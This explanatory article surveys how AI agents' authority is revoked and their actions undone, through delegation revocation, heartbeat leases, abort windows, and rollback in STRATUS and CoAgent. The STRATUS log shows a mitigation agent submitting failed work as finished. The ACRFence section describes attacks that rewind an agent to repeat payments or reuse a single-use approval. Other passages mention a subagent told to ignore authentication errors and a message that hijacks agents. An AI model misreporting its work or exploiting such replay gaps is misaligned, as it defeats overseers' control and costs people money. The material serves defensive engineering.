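These are the agents that lose all their authority when a delegation is withdrawn. An agent is in this set only if every chain leading to it used that delegation.

| Withdrawn delegation | VERA revokes | Revoking all descendants stops |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | Nobody | C and D |
| shop → A | A | A, C and D |
| A → C and B → C together | C and D | C and D |

The last row shows why a system has to calculate the effects of simultaneous withdrawals together. Withdrawing either delegation alone revokes nobody, so a program that handled the two separately and combined the answers would leave C and D running. Liu, Yu and Jiang tried this shortcut on 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. That figure doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in practice, but a company that has just discovered a compromised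 key may well withdraw several delegations at once.

They also replayed the rule on recorded runs of LangGraph. VERA kept the shared agent in all 320 withdrawals where it still had another valid parent, while revoking all descendants stopped it each time. The 320 cases come from 25 combinations of workflow and input, each repeated 20 times, so they are not independent. Revoking only one organisation's own agents led to the opposite error, stopping too few agents, in all 880 cases where agents at another organisation also had to be revoked.

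VERA assumes that one valid chain is enough to authorise an agent. If C needed approval from both A and B, withdrawing either approval should stop it, and the formula would have to change. The rule also determines only which agents keep their authority, not what happens to their unfinished tasks. Because C is still running for finance, it could go on to pay the ten refunds that A assigned to it.

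Zhu and Wang address this by recording the authority behind each task as well as each agent. A task that started under A may continue under B only if a fresh check finds that B's authority is sufficient by itself. The task must not change or gain wider effects. Finance's permission covers suppliers, not customer refunds, so the refunds would fail this check and the fence would block them. If a task had needed approval from both A and B from the start, B's approval alone would not let it continue. These rules prevent a shared subagent from continuing work whose permission has been withdrawn just because someone else also uses that subagent.

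### Seventeen tests and no real providers

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol on 17 cases, and all 17 gave the results they had specified in advance. In the most informative cases, a separate process with an effect already scheduled acknowledges a cancel request and then tries to carry out the effect anyway.

| What the test did | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | Accepted in both cases |
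| Cancelled the task and retired the epoch | Accepted in the one case |
| Cancelled the task, retired the epoch and put up a fence | Rejected in both cases |
| Restarted the ledger after fencing | Rejected in the one case |
| Used a process that had opened the ledger before the epoch ended | Rejected in the one case |

The process had scheduled the effect before any of these measures began, so the difference came from the fence rather than the timing. Among the other cases, an open task and a message still in transit both gave "not quiescent", and two cases with missing evidence gave "indeterminate". Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate program to check the records. It agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that they had deliberately falsified.

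But the suite used no real providers. It ran a real process, but the "effects" were harmless entries in a local file, and names such as "queue" and "credential issuer" stood for types of service. A perfect score therefore shows that the program follows its design, not that a payment company would add the necessary fence, list its pending work or issue the receipts. Without those, the shop would get "indeterminate".

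A "quiescent" certificate also doesn't undo anything, so refunds that the payment company accepted before its fence remain paid. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking access can't recall information that somebody has already received.

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested on real servers how revocations reach the places that enforce them. They ran 16 cloud machines with eight gateways, programs that check permission before passing on a tool call. Two receivers relayed revocations to four gateways each. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its gateways let through all 112 calls they handled, out of 225 in total. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second deployment. With the connection working, no calls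 got through.

The share of about half reflects how many gateways the researchers cut off, so it doesn't measure how common such faults are. But the test shows that a revocation may be acknowledged and safely stored yet have no effect. When the researchers repeated the test with an agent choosing its own actions, the agent made 145 changes to files and databases after the blocked revocation and none after a working one. Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed enforcing it and a separate check has found no further effects during a set period. This supports Zhu and Wang's insistence that proof come from the place where effects happen.

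### Letting authority lapse

Full accounting requires a ledger, a fence at every provider and a receipt for every message. A simpler option is a lease, which ends a subagent's authority unless something keeps renewing it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases in 1989 as a way to keep copies of files consistent. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) adapts the idea to subagents.

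In this design, the parent agent produces a signed message called a heartbeat every few seconds, and its subagents attach a recent one to each request. The service receiving the request verifies the signature and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age, without having to contact anyone. When the parent stops, so do the heartbeats, and services soon refuse its subagents' requests. Nobody has to find the subagents or send them anything, so this also works for orphaned subagents whose parent crashed before it could pass on a shutdown signal.

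The longest time that a subagent can keep using its authority after the parent stops is

longest overrun = maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

With a maximum age of 30 seconds, a heartbeat every 10 seconds and clocks that differ by at most 1 second, this is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds. The sum includes the heartbeat interval because services measure age in whole 10-second periods. A heartbeat from the start of one period remains valid for that period and the next three, or 40 seconds. If the service's clock is a second slow, the heartbeat remains valid for one more second.

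The table applies this to a subagent that sends one €6 refund every two seconds, with 310 refunds left.

| Maximum age | Interval | Clock error | Longest overrun | Refunds sent after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 2 s | 1 s | 9 s | About 4 |
| 30 s | 10 s | 1 s | 41 s | About 20 |
| 30 s | 10 s | 15 s | 55 s | About 27 |
| Ordinary token valid for one hour | None | None | 3,600 s | All 310 |

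Deochake tested shorter settings, with a limit of 20 seconds, on five subagents running a small language model. After Deochake killed their parent, subagents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in the about 45 seconds before the measurement ended. Those that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and then none. In a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels, killing the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. Another subagent, instructed to ignore authentication errors and carry on, made ten attempts, but the services rejected them all.

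The same mechanism can stop legitimate work. If a network fault blocks the heartbeats for 40 seconds, every subagent loses its authority, including one halfway through repairing a mistake. Occasional losses matter much less because a subagent can miss several heartbeats in a row without losing its authority. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests. Operators can add a grace period, but three extra intervals would raise the 41-second limit to 71 seconds.

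Heartbeats show only that the parent is running, not that the operator still approves of it. If a stop button ended the model's loop but left the program that sends the heartbeats running, the subagents would keep their authority. Leases also don't shorten the time before someone presses stop. The shop's operator took twenty minutes to notice the wrong list, so noticing a few minutes earlier would save more money than cutting the overrun from 41 seconds to 9.

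The right lease length depends on how fast the agent works. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) suggests leases of 60 minutes for reading and 20 minutes for writing, which the issuer ends without the agent's cooperation. Twenty minutes may suit an agent that edits a few files, but the refund subagent could send 600 refunds in that time. The proposal therefore also needs services to check whether a lease has been revoked early while the agent works.

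*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting a credential by number of operations instead of by time. In a simulation, an agent making 100 calls per time step under a 60-step lease made 6,000 calls after its authority had been withdrawn. With a credential that needed renewing after every 50 calls, it made 50. A faster agent reaches that limit sooner but can't exceed it. However, agents have to renew more often, and an agent that can't reach the issuer has to stop.

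Such a limit applies to each credential separately, so subagents can exceed it together. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Together they buy two items without either breaking its own limit. A shared allowance, from which each agent reserves its part before acting, prevents this. Each agent must check what is left and reserve its part in a single step, or two agents could both take the last item. If the shop's subagents shared an allowance of ten refunds between renewals, withdrawing their authority would limit the further loss to €60, however many subagents there were.

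Leases and allowances are enough when a subagent acts only through direct requests to services that check its authority each time. They don't stop the instruction already waiting in the payment company's queue, which may go through at six without another check. After 41 seconds, the operator knows that the subagent can't send new refunds, but still has to find out what it has already passed on.

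## Undo with a deadline: abort windows and reversals by the receiving service

Only the payment company can cancel the ten refunds in its queue, and the shop can request this only if the company provides a way to do so. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that services build an undo into the calls they accept. NaSh is a design for a shell (a program that runs a user's commands) in which a language model turns plain-language requests into code.

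Under the proposal, a developer who writes a function for other programs to call also writes an "undo stub", a second function that reverses the first. Each reply to a call includes an "undo context", which gives the conditions for undoing the call, such as a time limit, and the information needed to start the undo. Some services may accept an undo only for a limited time, others may not offer one, and a cloud provider may reverse an action but keep the payment. Gray had already suggested that each step return the details of its own compensation, and the undo context adds a deadline. Gyawali and colleagues present the proposal as a direction for research, not a working system.

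*NaSh* also explains why users need long windows. Someone who gives instructions in plain language doesn't see the exact steps, and may notice a mistake only after many later operations. For files on the user's own computer, NaSh would therefore make changes at once and keep the old versions until disk space runs short. A remote service can't keep actions reversible for that long, because other people are waiting to know whether an action will be reversed.

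The undo stub also needs saved data to work from. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, every tool has a "prepare" step that saves this data. Before a command deletes a database, for example, the step copies the database's contents. CoAgent discards the copy when the agent's session commits, so the deletion can be undone only until then. It treats external emails and payments as irreversible, and refuses them until every agent ahead in the queue has committed.

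The NaSh proposal has a gap because the undo context arrives with the reply. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a business whose $200 hotel payment times out without a reply, like the shop's ninetieth refund. Under NaSh's scheme, the business would also have no undo context and would not know when the window closed. The payment service would have to let the business request the context again using the original request's idempotency key.

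### The earliest deadline governs

One service often calls several others. It then has to combine their undo contexts into one for its own caller, and Gyawali and colleagues suggest taking the earliest deadline and adding any limits of its own:

combined deadline = min(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ) − time needed to send the cancellations

Suppose a travel service books a trip for an agent on a Monday morning, on these invented terms.

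| Booking | Made at | Last moment to cancel | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert ticket, €80 | 10:00 | Monday 10:30 | €5 |
| Flight, €300 | 10:10 | Tuesday 10:10 | Nothing |
| Hotel, €200 | 10:20 | Thursday 18:00 | Nothing |

The traveller can undo the whole trip until 10:30 for €5. If the travel service needs two minutes to cancel all three bookings, it should accept cancellations only until 10:28. The trip's deadline is the earliest of the bookings' deadlines, and its cancellation cost is the sum of their fees, so a €20 hotel fee would raise the cost to €25.

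After 10:30 the traveller can still cancel the flight and the hotel, but not the €80 concert ticket. The travel service should therefore pass on the three separate contexts along with the combined one. It should also state deadlines as clock times, because an agent that receives "30 minutes" at 10:20 could easily take the deadline to be 10:50 instead of 10:30.

The order of booking also affects how long the traveller has to cancel everything. Here they have ten minutes after the last booking. If the service had booked the hotel first and the ticket last, at 10:20, the ticket's deadline would have been 10:50, and the traveller would have had thirty minutes. An agent should generally leave the action with the shortest window until last, provided the ticket won't sell out in the meantime.

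### Taking back an email

Gmail's undo works by delaying the message. The sender can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* says the message can't be recalled after that. The shop's agent sent 250 emails in 20 minutes, about one every five seconds. With a 30-second window on each, the operator could have stopped the last six.

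Recalling a delivered email requires control over the recipient's mailbox, which Microsoft's Exchange Online has within one organisation. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, a recall deletes the message from recipients' mailboxes, by default even if they have read it, and the system keeps trying for up to 24 hours. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) gives a default age limit of 365 days for messages that senders can recall, which administrators can set anywhere from five minutes to ten years. A recall doesn't remove copies that a recipient has forwarded by hand, and recipients who read the message still know what it said.

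An agent could easily misread the result of a recall. In Microsoft's message trace, the recall request has the status "Failed" whether or not the recall worked, because the system drops the request after processing it. A separate detail field shows the recall's outcome.

When a message goes to another organisation, the recipient's side decides whether it can be recalled. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced a feature, scheduled for August and September 2026, that lets an organisation recall messages it has sent to another. It is off by default, and works only if the receiving organisation has listed the sender's as trusted. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) points out that nothing similar exists for messages to Gmail or other outside services. The shop's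 customers probably use mostly personal addresses, so it could not recall its 250 delivered emails this way.

### Taking back a payment

The time allowed to cancel or reverse a payment ranges from none to several months. The terms below come from Capital One's *Cancel a scheduled bill payment*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.34 Procedures for cancellation and refund of remittance transfers*, Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* and Stripe's *How disputes work*.

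| Payment | Who can reverse it | For how long | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled bill payment | The payer | Until one business day before the sending date | An unpaid bill |
| Remittance, such as money sent to family abroad | The sender | 30 minutes, unless the recipient has already received the money | Nothing, since the refund includes fees |
| US bank transfer over the ACH network | The payer's side can ask, but the recipient's bank may refuse | Five banking days, for listed errors only | Any money the recipient has spent |
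| Card payment | The card issuer, if the cardholder disputes the charge | Usually 120 days | A fee for the merchant and a wait of two to three months |

The remittance rule is the closest to what NaSh proposes. The right to cancel ends early if the recipient picks up the cash, so an undo context has to state that condition as well as the deadline. The request has to reach the provider within 30 minutes, and the provider must honour the right to cancel even if its office closes before the 30 minutes are up.

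The five-day window for reversing a bank transfer gives the payer a weaker right. The errors that permit a reversal include duplicates, wrong amounts and wrong recipients, but a payer can't reverse a transfer because they failed to fund it. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) adds that the recipient's bank has no obligation to process a reversal and may return it if the account doesn't hold enough money. An agent shouldn't record the payment as undone until the money is back.

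The traveller may be able to dispute the ticket through a card chargeback long after the 30-minute window has closed, because the 120 days for a concert or hotel stay generally start on the date of the event. But the cardholder needs one of the recognised reasons, and the issuer decides. The merchant usually has 7 to 21 days to respond, and can't issue a separate refund while the dispute is open. This helps prevent the merchant from refunding the same money twice, since one agent might file a dispute while another asks the merchant for a refund. The shop can't use chargebacks to recover its mistaken refunds, because it was the one paying out.

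Some payments have no abort window. Zelle, a US service for sending money between bank accounts, says that a payment to an enrolled recipient arrives within minutes and can't be reversed. U.S. Bank's *How do I view, edit, or cancel bill payments?* rules out changes to same-day payments. If a bill isn't urgent, an agent can give its operator an abort window by scheduling the payment for later in the week.

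### What a window buys

The value of a window depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. As an illustration, suppose the time until someone notices follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m = 10 minutes. The share of mistakes noticed within a window of w minutes is then

1 − e^(−w/m)

A 30-second window catches about 5% of mistakes, and a 30-minute window catches about 95%. But if the window works by holding the action back, the longer window also makes everyone with a correct refund wait 30 minutes instead of 30 seconds.

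For the shop's 400 refunds, the expected loss from a wrong list was €48. Suppose each minute of delay costs the shop €0.50 in time answering customers who ask where their money is.

| Window | Mistakes caught | Expected loss avoided | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5% | €2.34 | €0.25 | €2.09 |
| 10 minutes | 63% | €30.34 | €5.00 | €25.34 |
| 23 minutes | 90% | €43.19 | €11.50 | €31.69 |
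| 30 minutes | 95% | €45.61 | €15.00 | €30.61 |
| 60 minutes | 99.8% | €47.88 | €30.00 | €17.88 |

If L is the expected loss and c the cost of delay per minute, the best window is

w = m × ln(L / (c × m))

which here is 10 × ln(48/5), or about 23 minutes. When L is no larger than c × m, the formula gives zero or less, and the shop should send the refunds at once. A login code is an obvious case, because a customer can't use one that arrives half an hour late.

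The exponential distribution probably underestimates how long some mistakes go unnoticed. It assumes that people notice almost all of them within an hour, but a wrong refund might go unnoticed until the accountant closes the month. If a fifth of mistakes take days to notice, the 30-minute window catches 76% instead of 95%, and doubling it to an hour adds only four percentage points. In that case, a short hold for mistakes noticed quickly, with reversal or compensation for the rest, would make more sense.

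### A general right to roll back

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "rollback infrastructure" for agents' actions in general, made up of ways to void or undo an action and interfaces for requesting this. Whoever runs the system that the action passed through would often have the power to reverse it. A bank could void a payment, for instance, and the administrators of a channel between agents could withdraw a message that hijacks every agent that reads it. Two users could also agree that a deal between their agents will be reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into breaking its rules.

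Chan and colleagues expect resistance from the businesses that would have to reverse agents' actions. An online merchant can't easily predict demand if the rate at which customers' agents cancel orders varies widely, and someone has to review the requests. Governments might have to intervene, as the US did by giving consumers the right to dispute fraudulent card charges.

They also worry about moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when others pay for their mistakes. Developers would have less reason to build good oversight, and users less reason to watch their agents. For example, if a rollback scheme fully reimbursed the shop for a wrong list, the shop would save €10 by not checking the list, and whoever funded the scheme would bear the expected €48 loss.

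Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms as a remedy, such as premiums, deductibles or co-payments. A flat premium gives the shop no reason to check the list, because it pays the same either way. A deductible is the part of each loss that the shop pays itself. At a 3% chance of error, any deductible above about €333 makes the €10 check worthwhile again. Chan and colleagues also leave open the possibility of offering rollback only for agents with a good record.

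They also leave the question of abuse open. Free cancellation encourages an agent to book ten hotel rooms and cancel nine of them a minute before the deadline. Email recall can be abused too. By default, Exchange deletes a recalled message without telling the recipient, so a supplier on a customer's trusted list could quote a low price and later remove the quote from the customer's mailbox. Administrators can turn on notices to recipients, and any organisation that lets outsiders recall messages should do so.

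### Why recipients want finality

The main objection to abort windows comes from recipients. A seller who ships goods loses them if the payment later falls through. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) quantifies this risk in a simulation where a merchant must ship within eight minutes, possibly before knowing whether the customer's payment will settle. The uncertainty comes from slow payment systems rather than a right to cancel, but the merchant faces the same choice of whether to ship before the payment is final.

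A policy that shipped at the first sign of payment made the right decision in 65.7% of tasks, but lost more money than any other policy on pairs of orders that looked identical and ended differently. A policy that did nothing irreversible until it had confirmed the outcome was right 85.4% of the time, but lost an average of $245.16 per case on orders where the outcome came only after the shipping deadline. These amounts depend on the simulated prices, but they illustrate why a stated deadline only partly answers the objection. A merchant with two days to ship can wait out a 30-minute window, but one with eight minutes has to ship before knowing the outcome or lose the order.

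Deposits help in cases where waiting doesn't, such as when a hotel holds a room and can keep €20 if the agent cancels. The deposit covers part of the hotel's risk, and an agent that cancels nine spare bookings loses €180. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) puts the whole price in escrow, where a program on a blockchain holds it until the seller delivers. The seller can see that the money exists, and the buyer can reclaim it if the hold expires before delivery.

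The danger is that a seller issues a ticket just as the buyer takes the money back. Their design therefore stops the seller from issuing tickets some time before the hold expires. The margin is

M = time to submit the payment + time to enter the blockchain + time to become final + clock error

If these were 60, 30, 10 and 5 seconds, a hold that expired at 11:00:00 would allow tickets only until 10:58:15. Refunds after that would follow the seller's own fare rules. XDC AI, the company behind the design, has not yet measured it in use. The buyer also has to trust the operator not to release the money without a genuine ticket.

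A third answer is to make whoever reverses a payment liable for doing it wrongly. Nacha's rules let the recipient's bank send back an improper reversal within 60 days for a consumer's account and two banking days for a business's. Wilful or reckless misuse on a large scale, such as 500 or more transfers, can bring a fine of up to $500,000. Card disputes work in almost the opposite way. Stripe takes the disputed amount and a fee from the merchant as soon as the cardholder disputes the charge, and outside Mexico it normally keeps the fee even if the merchant wins. If agents start filing disputes as readily as they make purchases, merchants will be paying for other people's mistakes, and the losing side should pay the fee instead.

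## Undoing changes already made: the STRATUS cloud repair agents

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud applications and undo the repairs that don't work. A company can undo a change on its own servers without anyone's consent, unlike a payer, who can reverse a payment only on terms that a bank or merchant accepts. But the company does need a record of the servers' earlier state.

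The applications run on Kubernetes, a program that spreads software over many machines and restarts whatever fails. One agent detects a fault and another looks for the cause, but neither can change anything. A mitigation agent then tries a repair. If the repair fails, an undo agent reverses it. Ordinary code rather than a model decides which agent runs next.

### A stack of earlier states

Kubernetes is well suited to undoing changes because an operator describes what should exist, such as three copies of a program, and Kubernetes changes the system until it matches. To reverse a change, STRATUS restores the description it recorded beforehand.

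STRATUS keeps these records on a stack, a list in which the newest entry comes off first. In one example, the mitigation agent deletes a running copy of a program and then changes the settings of a service called geo twice. The undo agent reverses the second change to geo, then the first, then the deletion. If it worked in the opposite order, geo would end up with the settings it had between the two changes. The undo agent is a language model, but it doesn't decide what any step restores. It just calls a rollback tool repeatedly until the stack is empty.

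STRATUS rejects actions that it can't undo, or converts them into ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It never lets an agent delete a namespace, a named group of resources, because that would also delete everything in the group. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may miss some destructive commands.

### The no-regression rule

To decide whether a repair has made things worse, Chen and colleagues give each state s of the system a severity score:

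µ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and the score is infinite if the whole system is down (written ⊥). With weights of 1, 3 and 5, a system with seven alerts, one broken commitment and one unhealthy machine scores 7 + 3 + 5 = 15.

Each repair is a transaction of at most K commands, with K set to 20. STRATUS records the state before the first command, s_pre, and looks at the state after the last, s_post. The rule is

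commit if s_post ≠ ⊥ and µ(s_post) ≤ µ(s_pre); otherwise restore s_pre

It rests on three assumptions: only one agent can change the system at a time, undo restores s_pre exactly, and no transaction exceeds K commands. If b is the severity when the detection agent finds the fault, then

µ(s) ≤ b, for every state s between transactions

The proof goes step by step. Reading doesn't change the system, a committed transaction leaves it no worse than before, and an undone transaction returns it to its earlier state. Severity therefore can't rise above b. The proof doesn't depend on the limit K, but K shortens the time during which a repair can make things worse.

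That time matters to customers because the guarantee doesn't cover what happens inside a transaction. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, and anyone using the application in between experiences the more severe problems.

STRATUS can also keep a repair that fixes some problems but causes a worse one. In the system above, a repair that clears six alerts but takes down a second machine scores 1 + 3 + 10 = 14, so STRATUS would keep it. The rule also can't catch harm that the score doesn't measure. If the online shop's agent sends 400 refunds to the wrong customers, every server stays healthy and the severity doesn't change.

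### A failed repair and the next attempt

Chen and colleagues publish the log of one repair. The test had reinstalled a hotel-booking application without its six storage classes, which tell Kubernetes what kind of storage to create, so the application's databases could not start.

The mitigation agent found one database waiting for a missing storage class and created that class. But it chose a type of storage from Amazon's cloud, which the test system didn't use, and all 117 test requests still failed. The agent submitted the work as finished anyway, and it failed the health checks.

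The undo agent called the rollback tool, which deleted the new class. A second call returned a message that nothing was left to undo. Deleting the class was essential because Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to the storage type of an existing class. If the wrong class had stayed, the agent would have received an error when it tried to correct it.

For the second attempt, the mitigation agent received a summary of the first. The agent listed the storage classes that other programs were using, checked their type, and created all six missing classes to match. Five minutes later, the 117 test requests succeeded. The summary also carried over a mistaken theory about another service, and the agent restarted that service despite finding nothing wrong with it.

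The log shows no severity score, and the formal rule might not have triggered this undo. It lets a repair commit if severity stays the same, and the wrong storage class left the application about as broken as before. In practice, STRATUS undoes any repair that fails its health checks, even if the repair did no harm. That is the better policy because the failed repair, though harmless, would have blocked the correct one here if left in place.

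### How much the undo helped

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which put faults into working copies of cloud applications. All the results below come from runs with GPT-4o, now an old model.

| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 faults repaired | ITBench, 18 faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
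| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS repaired nine faults when it undid its changes before each retry, and three when it retried from whatever state the last attempt had left. With a single attempt it repaired two, fewer than the six that AIOpsLab's own agent repaired. Its advantage therefore came from retrying from a clean state. STRATUS averaged 812 seconds and $0.88 per fault, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for AIOpsLab's agent.

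On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the 18 problems, STRATUS could clear the fault by restarting the affected programs, because the benchmark didn't reintroduce the fault after a restart. Restarting would not fix a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting. Success on ITBench also depends mainly on whether the alerts have stopped, so other changes an agent leaves behind don't lower its score.

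These tests are small, with 13 and 18 problems. They don't measure how often undo restored the earlier state exactly or show how the method works for a company with real customers. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) lists this kind of rollback among practices whose evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Letting a model write the undo

Undoing changes is relatively easy for STRATUS because Kubernetes can restore most earlier states from a description of them. Many other services need a specific reverse action, which someone has to write.

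*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for letting agents act first and reversing unwanted actions afterwards. It argues that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check the code that will produce it, so a person reviews what the agent has done and either keeps or reverses it. For actions that can't be reversed, GoEX limits the damage by restricting what the agent can reach. For example, a user might accept the risk of a misdelivered pizza but deny the agent access to their bank account.

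In GoEX, either a developer supplies the reverse action or a model writes it. GoEX records whether a model's attempt worked, so that the model is "wrong at most once" for each kind of action, but even one mistake can't be undone if the action deleted the only copy of something. For databases, GoEX can first test an action and its reverse on a miniature database that the model has made up. If the model has misunderstood the real database, the test can miss the resulting errors. The alternative is to leave the database transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change, which guarantees the undo but makes other users wait.

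*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a model write the compensations before the task starts. For each step in a saga, the model defines one agent to carry it out and another to compensate for it. SagaLLM then checks the plan, including the compensations, and revises it until it passes. If a flight booking fails later, the compensation cancels the reservation, restores the money to the trip's budget and prompts a review of the hotel and train. A map of the dependencies between bookings shows what else has to change.

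There is little evidence that these compensations work. Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems, such as getting a family to Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. These problems test whether a system can revise a plan, not whether it can cancel real bookings. Chang and Geng give no success rate for the compensations and leave formal verification of the generated code to future work.

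### Why a deletion needs its undo first

Checking a compensation more carefully doesn't help if the information it needs is gone. After an agent deletes a database, neither a programmer nor a model can work out what the rows contained. The prepare step in *CoAgent* therefore copies the data first. Every tool that can be undone also has an execute step, which makes the change, and a reverse script, which restores the earlier state from the copy.

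CoAgent can run the reverse script at any time without asking the model, although a model does write the script. A separate agent called the ToolSmith, which can read the target system but not change it, builds tools on request. Over 71 AIOpsLab tasks, it built 25 tools from scratch, 12 of which could make changes. All 12 had a runnable reverse script, but the paper doesn't report how accurately each one restored the earlier state.

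When several agents work at the same time, CoAgent ranks them at launch and lets their reversible changes take effect immediately. If a higher-ranked agent later changes the same resource, CoAgent can reverse the lower-ranked agent's change, apply both changes in the right order, and tell the affected agent to reconsider. Emails and payments can't have a reverse script, so CoAgent makes them wait for the higher-ranked agents.

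Suppose one agent is correcting the shop's customer list while a lower-ranked agent prepares to email everyone on it. CoAgent holds the emails until the first agent commits the list. But this delay only prevents conflicts between agents. CoAgent still releases the emails if the committed list is wrong, and it would not delay an email from the first agent itself.

### When the undo stops halfway

The no-regression proof assumes that undo always works. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult, especially for an application's own data and for actions that reach external services.

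One example repair in the STRATUS paper shows why a partial undo is dangerous. The mitigation agent shuts down all copies of a program, installs a bad version, and starts three copies again. Severity rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS has to undo the repair. The undo agent works backwards, so its first step is to shut the three copies down. If it loses its connection after that step, no copies of the program are left running.

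The safest response is usually to continue the undo. As in Cordon's crash recovery, the last step may have worked without leaving a record, so every step has to be safe to run twice. *CoAgent* distinguishes changes that set a value outright from changes that build on the existing value. Suppose an agent has raised the number of copies from three to five. "Set the number to three" leaves three copies however many times it runs, but "remove two" leaves one copy if it runs twice. An undo should therefore set values outright where it can. A payment needs an idempotency key because sending money always builds on the existing balance.

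An entry should also stay on the list until a check confirms that its undo worked. SagaLLM includes such a check after compensation and before it plans again. If one step can't be undone after repeated attempts, the software can still undo unrelated steps. For instance, it can cancel a hotel booking even if the airline refuses to cancel the flight. The operator then needs a list of what the software has restored and what it hasn't. No agent should start a new repair in the meantime, because STRATUS did badly on AIOpsLab when it built on failed attempts.

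### An agent that has forgotten its own payment

STRATUS restores the cloud and gives the agent a summary of what happened. By contrast, restoring an agent from a checkpoint returns its memory to an earlier point but doesn't undo the payments it made or the emails it sent.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob, using a random reference number. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt, and the service's reply crashes the agent. The agent's software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it sends another $500 with a new reference number, and the bank treats this as a separate payment. Bob can repeat this for as long as the software keeps restoring the agent.

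Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a checkpoint restore and in none of the ten without one. The test is too small to show how common the problem is, but they also found that users of 12 agent frameworks had reported repeated or leftover tool effects, including duplicate emails and card charges. Some of these effects came from ordinary retries, not checkpoints.

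A restore can also bring back a used permission. In the second attack, an employee gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the approval and has it delete a different customer's data. The attack worked in both trials when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. It failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

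Their proposed defence, also called ACRFence, would log irreversible actions outside the agent's memory. After a restore, a model would compare each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the old reply without repeating the action. If it differs, for example in the recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues had not built it when they published. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since added a repair of this type to the software that saves and restores checkpoints.

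The comparison is a weak point because a model has to judge whether two requests mean the same thing. A customer may be owed €6 on each of two orders, and the second refund could easily look like a repeat of the first. When a task already has a unique label, such as an order number, ordinary code should create the idempotency key from it, so that the restored agent sends the same key as before. The model then needs to judge only actions that have no such label or that go to services that don't accept keys.

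### Improvise the undo or write it in advance?

The best argument for improvising an undo is that an agent with a command line can make changes no developer foresaw, and several small mistakes can combine into damage that no prepared undo would repair. When GoEX has no stored reverse action, it asks a model for one. Not trying would sometimes leave the damage in place.

But an improvised undo is riskier than a prepared one. If the model made the mistake because it misunderstood the system, it may still misunderstand it. The data it needs may be gone, and nobody has tested the new commands. An error in the undo creates a second problem to undo, just as an invented account number would in a repair payment. None of these papers compares improvised and prepared undos directly, so this judgement is based on how each can fail, not on measured success rates.

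*CoAgent* offers a sensible compromise by letting a model write the undo script but requiring it before the action. Someone can then test the script on a copy, and the prepare step saves the real data. If something goes wrong, software runs the script with the recorded values, so a model doesn't have to reconstruct them. For a payment or a production database, an agent without a prepared undo should have to ask before it acts. If damage occurs anyway, a model can suggest a repair, but a person should approve it as a new action with its own risks. Improvising is fine on a disposable test system, where a failed undo does little harm.

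Chen and colleagues are also exploring whether a model could choose which changes on the stack to reverse, so that a retry could keep the useful parts of a failed repair. The model would choose among recorded states, which is safer than writing new commands. But reversing only some changes can produce a combination of settings that has never run, so STRATUS would have to check the system's health again.

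## Recalling output that other agents have already used: the Airlock experiments

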